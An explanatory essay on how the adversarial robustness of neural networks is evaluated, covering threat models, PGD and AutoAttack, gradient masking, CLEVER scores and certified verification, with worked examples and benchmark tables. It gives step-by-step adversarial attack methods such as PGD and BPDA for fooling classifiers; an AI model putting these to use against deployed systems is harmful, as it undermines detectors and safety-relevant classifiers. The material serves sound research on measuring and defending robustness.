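# Explanations and numbers in the evaluation of adversarial robustness

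## Adversarial examples and what an evaluation can report

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. What it computes depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs the name of an object. If it correctly labels a photograph "panda", someone can change that label by shifting the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from this panda example, more than a decade after the first such images.

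Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right output under such changes. An evaluator can report a number, such as the share of images that still get the right label under attack, or a proven limit on the damage. The evaluator can also explain what in the network or its training data causes the failure. These are all the same piece of work for very simple classifiers, but they have become separate kinds of research for the networks people use. Researchers disagree about which should count when deciding whether to trust a system.

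### How researchers found them

Two groups found adversarial examples in neural networks at about the same time, one trying to break classifiers and the other trying to understand them.

The first group came from computer security, where spam had already made the problem familiar. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, goes back to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The spammer disguises the words that count most heavily against the message and adds some that count in its favour, while keeping the email readable. For a while people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 one team reported that its most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious PDF files it tried against a nonlinear detector. But that strategy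 suited linear classifiers, as Biggio and Roli point out, so its failure was poor evidence that an attack designed for nonlinear ones would fail too.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) presented the better-aimed attack. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. It got malicious PDFs past nonlinear classifiers too, including neural networks.

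The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), wanted to see what image networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object, which would have shown what the network relied on. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. The researchers picked one set of altered photographs at random, and the network labelled them all "ostrich". On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images "adversarial examples".

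So an attempt at explanation turned up a failure that nobody could explain, along with a procedure for producing more of it.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, because an attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a picture of a bus. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

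The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. For a malware detector, the only error that matters much is labeling a malicious file harmless. Researchers usually make the "white-box" assumption that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues borrow the reasoning from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and lacks only the key.

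For images, the capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the threat model allows under a chosen measure of distance. The two most common measures are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures, so it is the larger change under L-infinity and the smaller one under L2.

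This affects what counts as a refutation. Suppose a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, and somebody fools it with an L-infinity change of 0.1. Carlini and colleagues discuss nearly this case and conclude that the finding is useful but does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover such changes. (On the digit image above, that change could have an L2 length of 2.8, well over the limit of 1.5.) Some threat models don't involve small changes at all. The PDF attacker in *Evasion attacks* could add keywords to a file but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt the file.

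### A rate, a bound and a cause

With a threat model in place, robustness becomes a definite quantity. One common version is the expected worst-case loss:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f the network, and L a penalty for wrong outputs. The outer average is easy to estimate from a few hundred test inputs. The maximum is harder because it runs over every allowed change, and sampling is a bad way to find a rare worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. Evaluators usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it from above or below.

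One way to measure robustness is to attack the network. The evaluator searches for a harmful change to each test input and counts how many inputs keep their correct label. The share that do is the robust accuracy, which measures how often this attack failed. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack, because a stronger search could find changes that this one missed. How tight the bound is depends on the search. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for defended networks, warns that a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can make a network look more robust than it is.

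The other way is to prove, for each test input, that no allowed change alters the prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have a certificate and are labeled correctly. Accuracy on those test inputs cannot fall below this number under any allowed attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy may underestimate robustness, because an input can lack a certificate only because the proof method was too crude. In *SoK*, a survey of certified methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe attack and proof as approaching the same goal, with attack overestimating robustness and proof underestimating it.

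Suppose a network labels 100 test images correctly, an attack flips 40 of them, and a verifier (a program that attempts the proofs) certifies 45. The true number of robust images is then between 45 and 60, with 15 images undecided. In practice, the gap can be wide. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) reports both bounds for a small digit classifier, as distances instead of image counts. On average, the proofs covered L-infinity changes up to 0.0247, and the smallest change that an attack found was 0.0856, so the true value could be anywhere in that 3.5-fold range. *RobustBench* omits lower bounds, on the ground that upper bounds are typically much tighter.

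Closing that gap completely would still not explain why the network fails. An explanation of a failure states what in the network or its data causes it, specifically enough to predict further failures. The PDF study contains a good one. Its linear detector used counts of keywords in a file, and the attack got past it almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Biggio and colleagues found that the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight, in most cases "/Linearized", until it reached the cap on that count, and then moved on to the next largest. Knowing this, someone can predict how to disguise a new malicious file and see which weights to worry about. The explanation does not by itself give the rate at which files get past the detector.

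### A case where all three coincide

Suppose a linear classifier has three input features with weights 3, −1 and 2. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. If the total for some input is 1.2, an attacker has to lower it by 1.2 to change the output. This amount is called the margin.

Let the attacker change each feature by at most ε, which is an L-infinity budget. Lowering the first feature by ε takes 3ε off the total. The second feature has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it, which takes off ε. Lowering the third takes off 2ε. No allowed change to any feature does more harm than these, so the largest possible drop is

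3ε + 1ε + 2ε = 6ε

and the total reaches zero when 6ε = 1.2, that is, at ε = 0.2.

That line contains an attack, since changing the features by −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 flips the answer to "no". It also contains a proof that no smaller budget is enough, because for any ε below 0.2 the total stays at or above 1.2 − 6ε, which is positive. The upper and lower bounds on the budget needed to flip the answer therefore meet at 0.2. The three terms also show the cause of the flip: the features contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 of the 1.2 shift, or 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. This explanation can be tested. It predicts that if the attacker can't change the first feature, the largest drop becomes 3ε and the budget needed doubles to 0.4, which is correct.

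The shares depend on the threat model, though, so an explanation of why an attack works is partly an explanation of what the attacker could do. Under an L2 budget, the attacker does best by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The smallest change that flips the answer then has length 1.2/√(9 + 1 + 4), about 0.32, and the features contribute 9/14, 1/14 and 4/14 of the shift. The first feature's share rises from 50% to 64%, although the classifier and input are the same.

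Size causes a different problem, because a person can learn very little from looking at an explanation that involves many weights. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran this calculation on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction. For a linear model, that is exactly the worst change within the budget, so the attack again gives the same result as a proof. The explanation is complete and correct, but it now involves 784 weights instead of three, and when the researchers printed the harmful pattern as a picture, it had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

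### Why they separate in a deep network

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear (*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020). Its input space divides into regions, and inside each region the network behaves like a linear classifier with its own weights. Crossing into another region switches some units on or off, which changes the linear classifier's weights.

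A single ReLU can make a gradient-based attack miss an adversarial example. Let the score be 1 + x − 3·max(0, x − 0.1), let the input be x = 0, and let the attacker move x by up to 0.8 either way. At x = 0 the ReLU is off and the weight in effect is +1, so an attack that follows the gradient lowers x. At −0.8 the score is still 0.2, and the attack fails. But above x = 0.1 the ReLU switches on and the weight becomes −2, so the score reaches zero at x = 0.65, which is within the budget. An evaluation that relied on this attack would wrongly report the input as robust. The weight at the starting point, which was the whole explanation in the linear example, has the wrong sign here. A proof has to treat the cases where the ReLU is on and off separately.

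This problem is easy to spot by hand with one unit, but every part of it is worse in real networks, where attacks can stall without warning. Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed much more robust than the other classifiers they tried. They traced this to flat regions where the gradient was close to zero, which stopped the search after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, far more of the attacks on those networks succeeded.

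Proofs are difficult because the number of cases can be very large. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that n ReLUs can split a problem into as many as 2ⁿ linear ones. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, linear problems. This worst case is probably misleading. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a freshly initialised network the average number of linear regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units, and Katz and colleagues did prove several properties of the aircraft networks, because their program could ignore many of the units. Still, they show that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

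For a nonlinear network, a short list of weights no longer explains a failure. A list computed at one photograph holds only in the region around that photograph, and the misclassified image may lie outside it. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear explanation still carries over fairly well, because networks behave almost linearly near a typical input. Their one-step attack made a nonlinear digit network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, which is decent evidence that near-linearity causes many failures. When such an attack fails on an input, however, someone still has to find out whether the network is robust there or the attack searched in the wrong direction.

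Researchers who measure robustness by attack hold that a claim of robustness is only as credible as the strongest attempt to break it, and that attacks can be run on networks of any size. Those who prove guarantees hold that a failed attack never rules out a better one, so only a certificate can settle what an attacker within the threat model can do. Those who explain failures hold that neither attack results nor certificates cover inputs and attackers outside the test, and that predicting or repairing those failures requires knowing their cause.

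## The case for measuring robustness by attack

Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value, and the people who publish it know that somebody may lower it. They count this as a strength because others can test the claim without a theory of the network. If a paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%, anyone can refute it by getting the network to mislabel more than 40% of the test images within the same budget. An attack also runs on networks far too large for an exact proof. And if everyone uses the same attack and threat model, the results are comparable even for networks that have nothing else in common.

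The longest series of comparable results is for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels. On RobustBench's public leaderboard, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones. A network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 labels 44.04% of the attacked images correctly. They used adversarial training, in which researchers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. The top network as of April 2026, from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with scale, reaches 73.71%. All of these networks faced the same standard set of attacks, so differences in testing can't easily explain the rise of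 almost 30 points since 2018.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in use are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less sure of the correct label. For an L-infinity budget, the procedure is then:

1. Start at the test image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells the attacker for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
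3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. If a value has left the allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

In symbols, xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ)), where η is the step size and P is the projection. Suppose a pixel value starts at level 100 and the budget is eight levels, so it can range from 92 to 108. With a step of two levels, four steps in the same direction bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

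The random start helps when the gradient at the original input points the wrong way. In the one-ReLU example, the attack that started at x = 0 moved away from the failure at x = 0.65. A random start between −0.8 and 0.8 has a 44% chance of landing above 0.1, where the ReLU is on, and from there the gradient leads to the failure. Five random starts all miss it only about 6% of the time. Real images have thousands of dimensions instead of one, so nobody can calculate the chance of a miss this way.

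Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size as another reason PGD can fail. The result depends heavily on the step size, and for most choices the loss stops rising after a few steps. An attack reported with a thousand steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with fifty.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes another failure. It is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The network computes probabilities from the differences between raw scores called logits. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.12, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷,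 which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was exactly zero, and that PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change any prediction, made the attack work.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A training method that pushes logits far apart can produce it as a side effect.

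### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to choose. It runs them in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, which guards against a badly chosen one. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set iterations, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

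**APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. For a correctly classified image, this is minus the gap between the top two logits, divided by the gap between the first and the third. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying them by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, so large logits can't flatten this loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On one defended network, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one.

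**FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong one. It treats the boundary as flat near the current point. It uses the gradients of the logits instead of a loss, and it often works where masking has stopped PGD.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is included to test networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the input, uses only the network's output scores to judge them, and keeps each change that helps the attack.

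Croce and Hein's results show why all four are needed. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four defended CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. Madry and colleagues (2018), Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020) trained the networks. The budget was either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Network | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
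|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the Madry network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. On the other networks, an evaluator with only one attack could have badly overestimated robustness. APGD-CE rarely fooled the Pang network, while APGD-DLR fooled it on every image, and FAB found no adversarial examples on the Xiao network. APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Across the deterministic networks in the study, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind.

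Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It needs no tuning, so people who don't specialise in attacks can use it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how networks leak their training data, used it for a side measurement on 1,024 images per network.

### The leaderboard's rules

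AutoAttack is only reliable on certain kinds of network, so *RobustBench* restricts what researchers may submit. A network must in general have non-zero gradients, which rules out defences that round the input to a few levels. It must always give the same output for the same input, because randomness makes the gradients noisy and the meaning of robust accuracy unclear. It must also not solve an optimisation problem for each input, because computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or takes a great deal of computation. The benchmark's organisers argue that defences which break these rules mostly obstruct attacks without making the network much more robust. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can improve robustness, and they promise to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded networks.

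Submitters must publish a paper and share the trained network, and the organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found with any attack. This figure matters when testing a network properly requires an adaptive attack, one designed against its particular defence.

The standard example is the Xiao network, whose robust accuracy fell by more than ten points when Square Attack was run after the gradient attacks. Square Attack uses only a network's outputs. Gradient attacks use more information and should do better, so this result suggests a problem with the gradients. When the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

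The warning misses some inflated scores. In the April 2026 leaderboard, MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top-ranked network, has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, with no warning. An adaptive attack that replaced this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the network without the addition. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the entry was tested on adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from.

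For this reason, 73.71% is the best current figure for CIFAR-10 only among networks on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, which seems to be the highest published AutoAttack score for a network that isn't on the April leaderboard. That score may well hold up, but the researchers measured it themselves, and after MeanSparse a lead of 1.26 points under AutoAttack alone isn't enough to settle the ranking.

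### Curves and rankings of attacks

The perturbation budget of 8/255 is a convention. One network might have 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255, while another has 55% and 30%. An evaluator who tests only at 8/255 would rank the first network higher, even though the second is more robust at 16/255. Evaluators can instead report the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Minimum-distance attacks produce the curve in one run, whereas running AutoAttack again at every budget would be slow. For each image, they search for the smallest change that flips the label. Suppose that for five images the smallest changes found have lengths 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. These lengths determine robust accuracy at every budget. At a budget of 3, the attacker can flip two of the five labels, so robust accuracy is 60%. At a budget of 6, the attacker can flip four, so robust accuracy is 20%.

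The choice of budget changes rankings. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and found that 17 moved by at least five places under L2 when the budget differed from the leaderboard's. They instead rank defences by the area under the whole curve, which avoids choosing a single ε but gives weight to budgets that a particular user may not care about.

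These curves can also be used to grade attacks. AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark that compared more than a hundred attack implementations, takes the smallest change that any attack in its pool found for each image and plots the resulting curve, called the attack frontier. This is the strongest evaluation the pool can give. An attack's optimality index is the area it removes from under the curve of a perfectly robust network, divided by the area the frontier removes. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy without attack and the frontier reaches zero at ε = 10. A perfectly robust network would stay at 90% up to that point, giving an area of 9. If the area under the frontier is 4 and the area under one attack's curve is 4.5, that attack's optimality index is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 4) = 0.9.

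Scionis and colleagues used this index to build a successor to AutoAttack. Their program adds attacks to a set one at a time, choosing whichever improvement gains the most per extra pass through the network. They built the sets on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With a budget of 12,000 passes, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity.

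AutoAttack was already very good under L-infinity, though, scoring between 98.3% and 99.7% on those 13 networks. Its worst score under L2 was 93.7%. The practical gain may be as much in reduced computation as in attack strength. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack whose search can leave the perturbation budget before returning to it. The paper reports higher success than AutoAttack on 105 networks, with 38.3 times less computation.

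An index near 100% means that an attack does nearly as well as the other attacks in the pool, but all of them could be missing the same adversarial examples. Only a proven lower bound on robust accuracy can rule that out, and a few networks have one. The leaderboard includes a network with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier with 93.96% accuracy under attack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%. No attack could lower either network's measured accuracy by more than 0.7 points, which is good evidence that standard attacks can come close to the worst case. But both networks were trained to be easy to verify, and that training probably also makes it easier for attacks to get close to the worst case.

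### Why earlier numbers were too high

Critics of attack-based numbers can point to a long record of large overestimates of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Athalye and colleagues did this by working out why the existing attacks had failed. Some defences contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. For these, they ran the network unchanged but used a smooth substitute for that step when computing gradients. They called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it later lowered the MeanSparse score. Other defences altered the input at random, which made any single gradient mostly noise, so they averaged the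 gradient over many random draws. A third group passed the input through such a long chain of computation that gradients vanished or exploded. For these, they rewrote the problem so that the attack no longer had to go through the chain.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published evaluation guidelines that tell researchers to design an attack against their own defence. Many did, but it helped less than one would hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen recent defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks, and broke all thirteen. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a researcher who has spent months making a defence work has little reason to spend as long on breaking it.

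In the same year, Croce and Hein ran the first large test of AutoAttack, on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. They found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop was over 10 points for 13 of the networks and over 30 points for 8. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the exception, the accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of the accuracy under an attack that needed much more computation. They also tested nine cases with randomised networks, and robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven.

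The problem has persisted. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review combined with a testing tool, describes work from 2025 on defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Earlier evaluations had incorrectly computed the gradients through the cleaning process and tried too few random draws. The apparent robustness collapsed when both mistakes were corrected.

Each of these corrections began with someone explaining why an attack had failed. AutoAttack also came out of such explanations, since its step-size rule and second loss each fix a fault that Croce and Hein had found in PGD. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues (2022) made this kind of diagnosis systematic by defining six automatic checks on an attack while it runs, each with a matching repair. One check detects missing or zero gradients, and the repair is a smoother loss or a substitute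 for the step that causes them. Another detects that the loss was still rising when the attack stopped, which calls for more steps. A third detects what they call silent success, in which the attack passed through an adversarial example but the program returned only its final, harmless point. They also recommend removing the budget, because an attacker with no limits can always succeed, so any remaining failure must come from the attack.

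This supports those who want explanations, because an evaluator who had only the 52.4% figure for the Xiao network could not have told whether the network was robust or the attack was broken.

Those who favour measurement reply that diagnosis matters because it yields a better number. Researchers could see that the Xiao network's gradients were misleading without knowing what it had learned about cats and lorries. Once this diagnosis had led to a stronger attack, anyone could check the new robust accuracy by running the network on the altered images, without relying on the diagnosis. AutoAttack also corrected dozens of numbers using a few general facts about how PGD fails, without anyone studying the individual defences.

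The reply is mostly right about the record so far, though I would call the two approaches a division of labour if both sides accepted that. The explanations that changed the numbers were about attacks, and were much simpler than an account of why a network is vulnerable. The reply is weaker for defences that AutoAttack doesn't suit. Those still need an expert to work out how the defence operates, which has been hard to automate. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which language-model agents tried to break published defences. With that year's models, the best result was 75% on simplified exercises but only 21% on the original research code.

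### CLEVER, a score without an attack

If the problem is that attacks fail, one might try to measure robustness without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a score, CLEVER, that estimates a lower bound on the change needed to flip a label. It takes little enough compute to use on large image networks.

A score can't fall faster than its steepest slope. If the correct class leads by a margin g, and the lead never changes faster than L per unit of distance within some radius R of the input, then no change smaller than g/L can flip the label, as long as g/L is below R. In the one-ReLU example, the score starts at 1 and its steepest slope is −2, so the attacker must move by at least 0.5. The true distance is 0.65, so the bound is correct but a little low.

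Nobody can check a deep network's slope at every point, so CLEVER samples many batches of random points around the input, computes the size of the gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to these values and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of L. The score is g/L, capped at R.

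Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound. A lower bound is useful because it is never too high, but an estimate of one can be. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* showed that CLEVER can fail for the same reason that attacks do. In the one-ReLU example, rounding x to the nearest 0.1 before computing the model's score turns that score into a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jumps. Practically every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimated L is zero too, and CLEVER returns its cap, which is 0.8 if R is 0.8. But the label still flips at x = 0.65, where the input starts rounding to 0.7.

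CLEVER's theory assumes that the score has no jumps, so it doesn't cover a staircase. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help someone evaluating a network with a rounding step. Weng and colleagues gave a more practical answer in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They combined CLEVER with BPDA, which uses a smooth substitute for the rounding when computing gradients, and demonstrated it on a 121-layer image network. In the small example, ignoring the rounding when computing gradients restores the slopes of +1 and −2, and the CLEVER score returns to 0.5.

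This answers Goodfellow's example, provided the evaluator knows where the rounding is, which an adaptive attacker would also need to know. It doesn't answer his general point. If a network has a steep stretch too narrow for the random samples to hit, the CLEVER score will still be too high, and unlike a failed attack, it comes with no altered image that someone else could try to improve on.

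## The case for proven guarantees

CLEVER only estimates how far an input is from the nearest failure. Researchers who prove guarantees want a bound that can't turn out to be too high, and they regard the record of broken defences as their best argument. Attacks can reveal a network's failures but can't prove that it is safe. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, apply the argument to self-driving cars, medical images and malware detection, where a network that passes today's tests may fail against an attack developed later.

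The defender has to release the network first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as they like. So the defender needs a guarantee that covers every change the threat model allows, including changes nobody has tried. Failed attacks can't provide that guarantee, however many there are. For the linear classifier with weights 3, −1 and 2, one line of algebra covered infinitely many changes. Verification methods try to do the same for deep networks.

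Certificates are also useful after testing ends. Suppose a system receives a picture that someone may have altered by up to a distance r. If a proof shows that every picture within r of the received one gets the same label, then the unaltered original gets that label too, because it lies within r. The label may still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the system can act on certified predictions and abstain on the rest. A robust accuracy of 60% doesn't show whether an alteration could have changed the label of a particular picture.

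### Bounds and splits

Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the score

1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x)

where relu stands for a ReLU unit and a positive score means the correct label. The test input is x = 0 and the attacker may move it by up to 1, so x lies between −1 and 1. A person can see that the two ReLU terms add up to the size of x, so the score never falls below 0.5. A verifier has to establish this by a procedure that also works on networks with many thousands of units.

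The simplest procedure is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. Both x and −x range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The score is lowest if both output 1, which gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the score is always positive. The bound is too low because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

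Branch and bound fixes this by cutting the problem into pieces. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is off and the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is off and the bound is again 0.5. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the verifier has proved robustness. On a larger network, it computes a bound for each piece and sets the piece aside if the bound is positive. Otherwise it searches the piece for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the piece again, often by picking a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative and treating it as on in one half and off in the other. The procedure stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

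The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The network above extends to k inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each with its own pair of ReLUs, if the score is k + 0.5 minus the sum of all the ReLU outputs. The lowest possible score is 0.5 for every k, but interval bounds give a lower bound of 0.5 − k. Each split at zero raises the bound by 1 in both halves, so the bound becomes positive only after the verifier has split on all k inputs, which leaves 2ᵏ pieces. That is about a thousand pieces for k = 10 and a billion for k = 30.

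Better bounds can avoid most of this work. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead of giving it a range. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is 1, so the score is at least 0.5 without any split. The same calculation verifies the version with k inputs in one step, even when splitting would have needed a billion pieces. The lines are not exact, since at x = 0 the first line is at 0.5 while the ReLU outputs 0. This error happens not to matter here, but such errors can accumulate over many undecided units and several layers, so splitting is still necessary on hard problems.

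α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines the two techniques on graphics processors. It adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible, and it feeds the on-or-off assumption from each split back into the bounds. NeuralSAT, a rival tool, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off units turns out to be impossible or harmless, it records the conflict so that it doesn't have to examine the same combination again.

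### What verifiers can settle

Developers of these tools compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each problem on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

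A problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes the maximum score in the regular track 1,600. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and five other tools. It settled every problem on 16 of the 25 benchmarks. The table shows its results on six of them.

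| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
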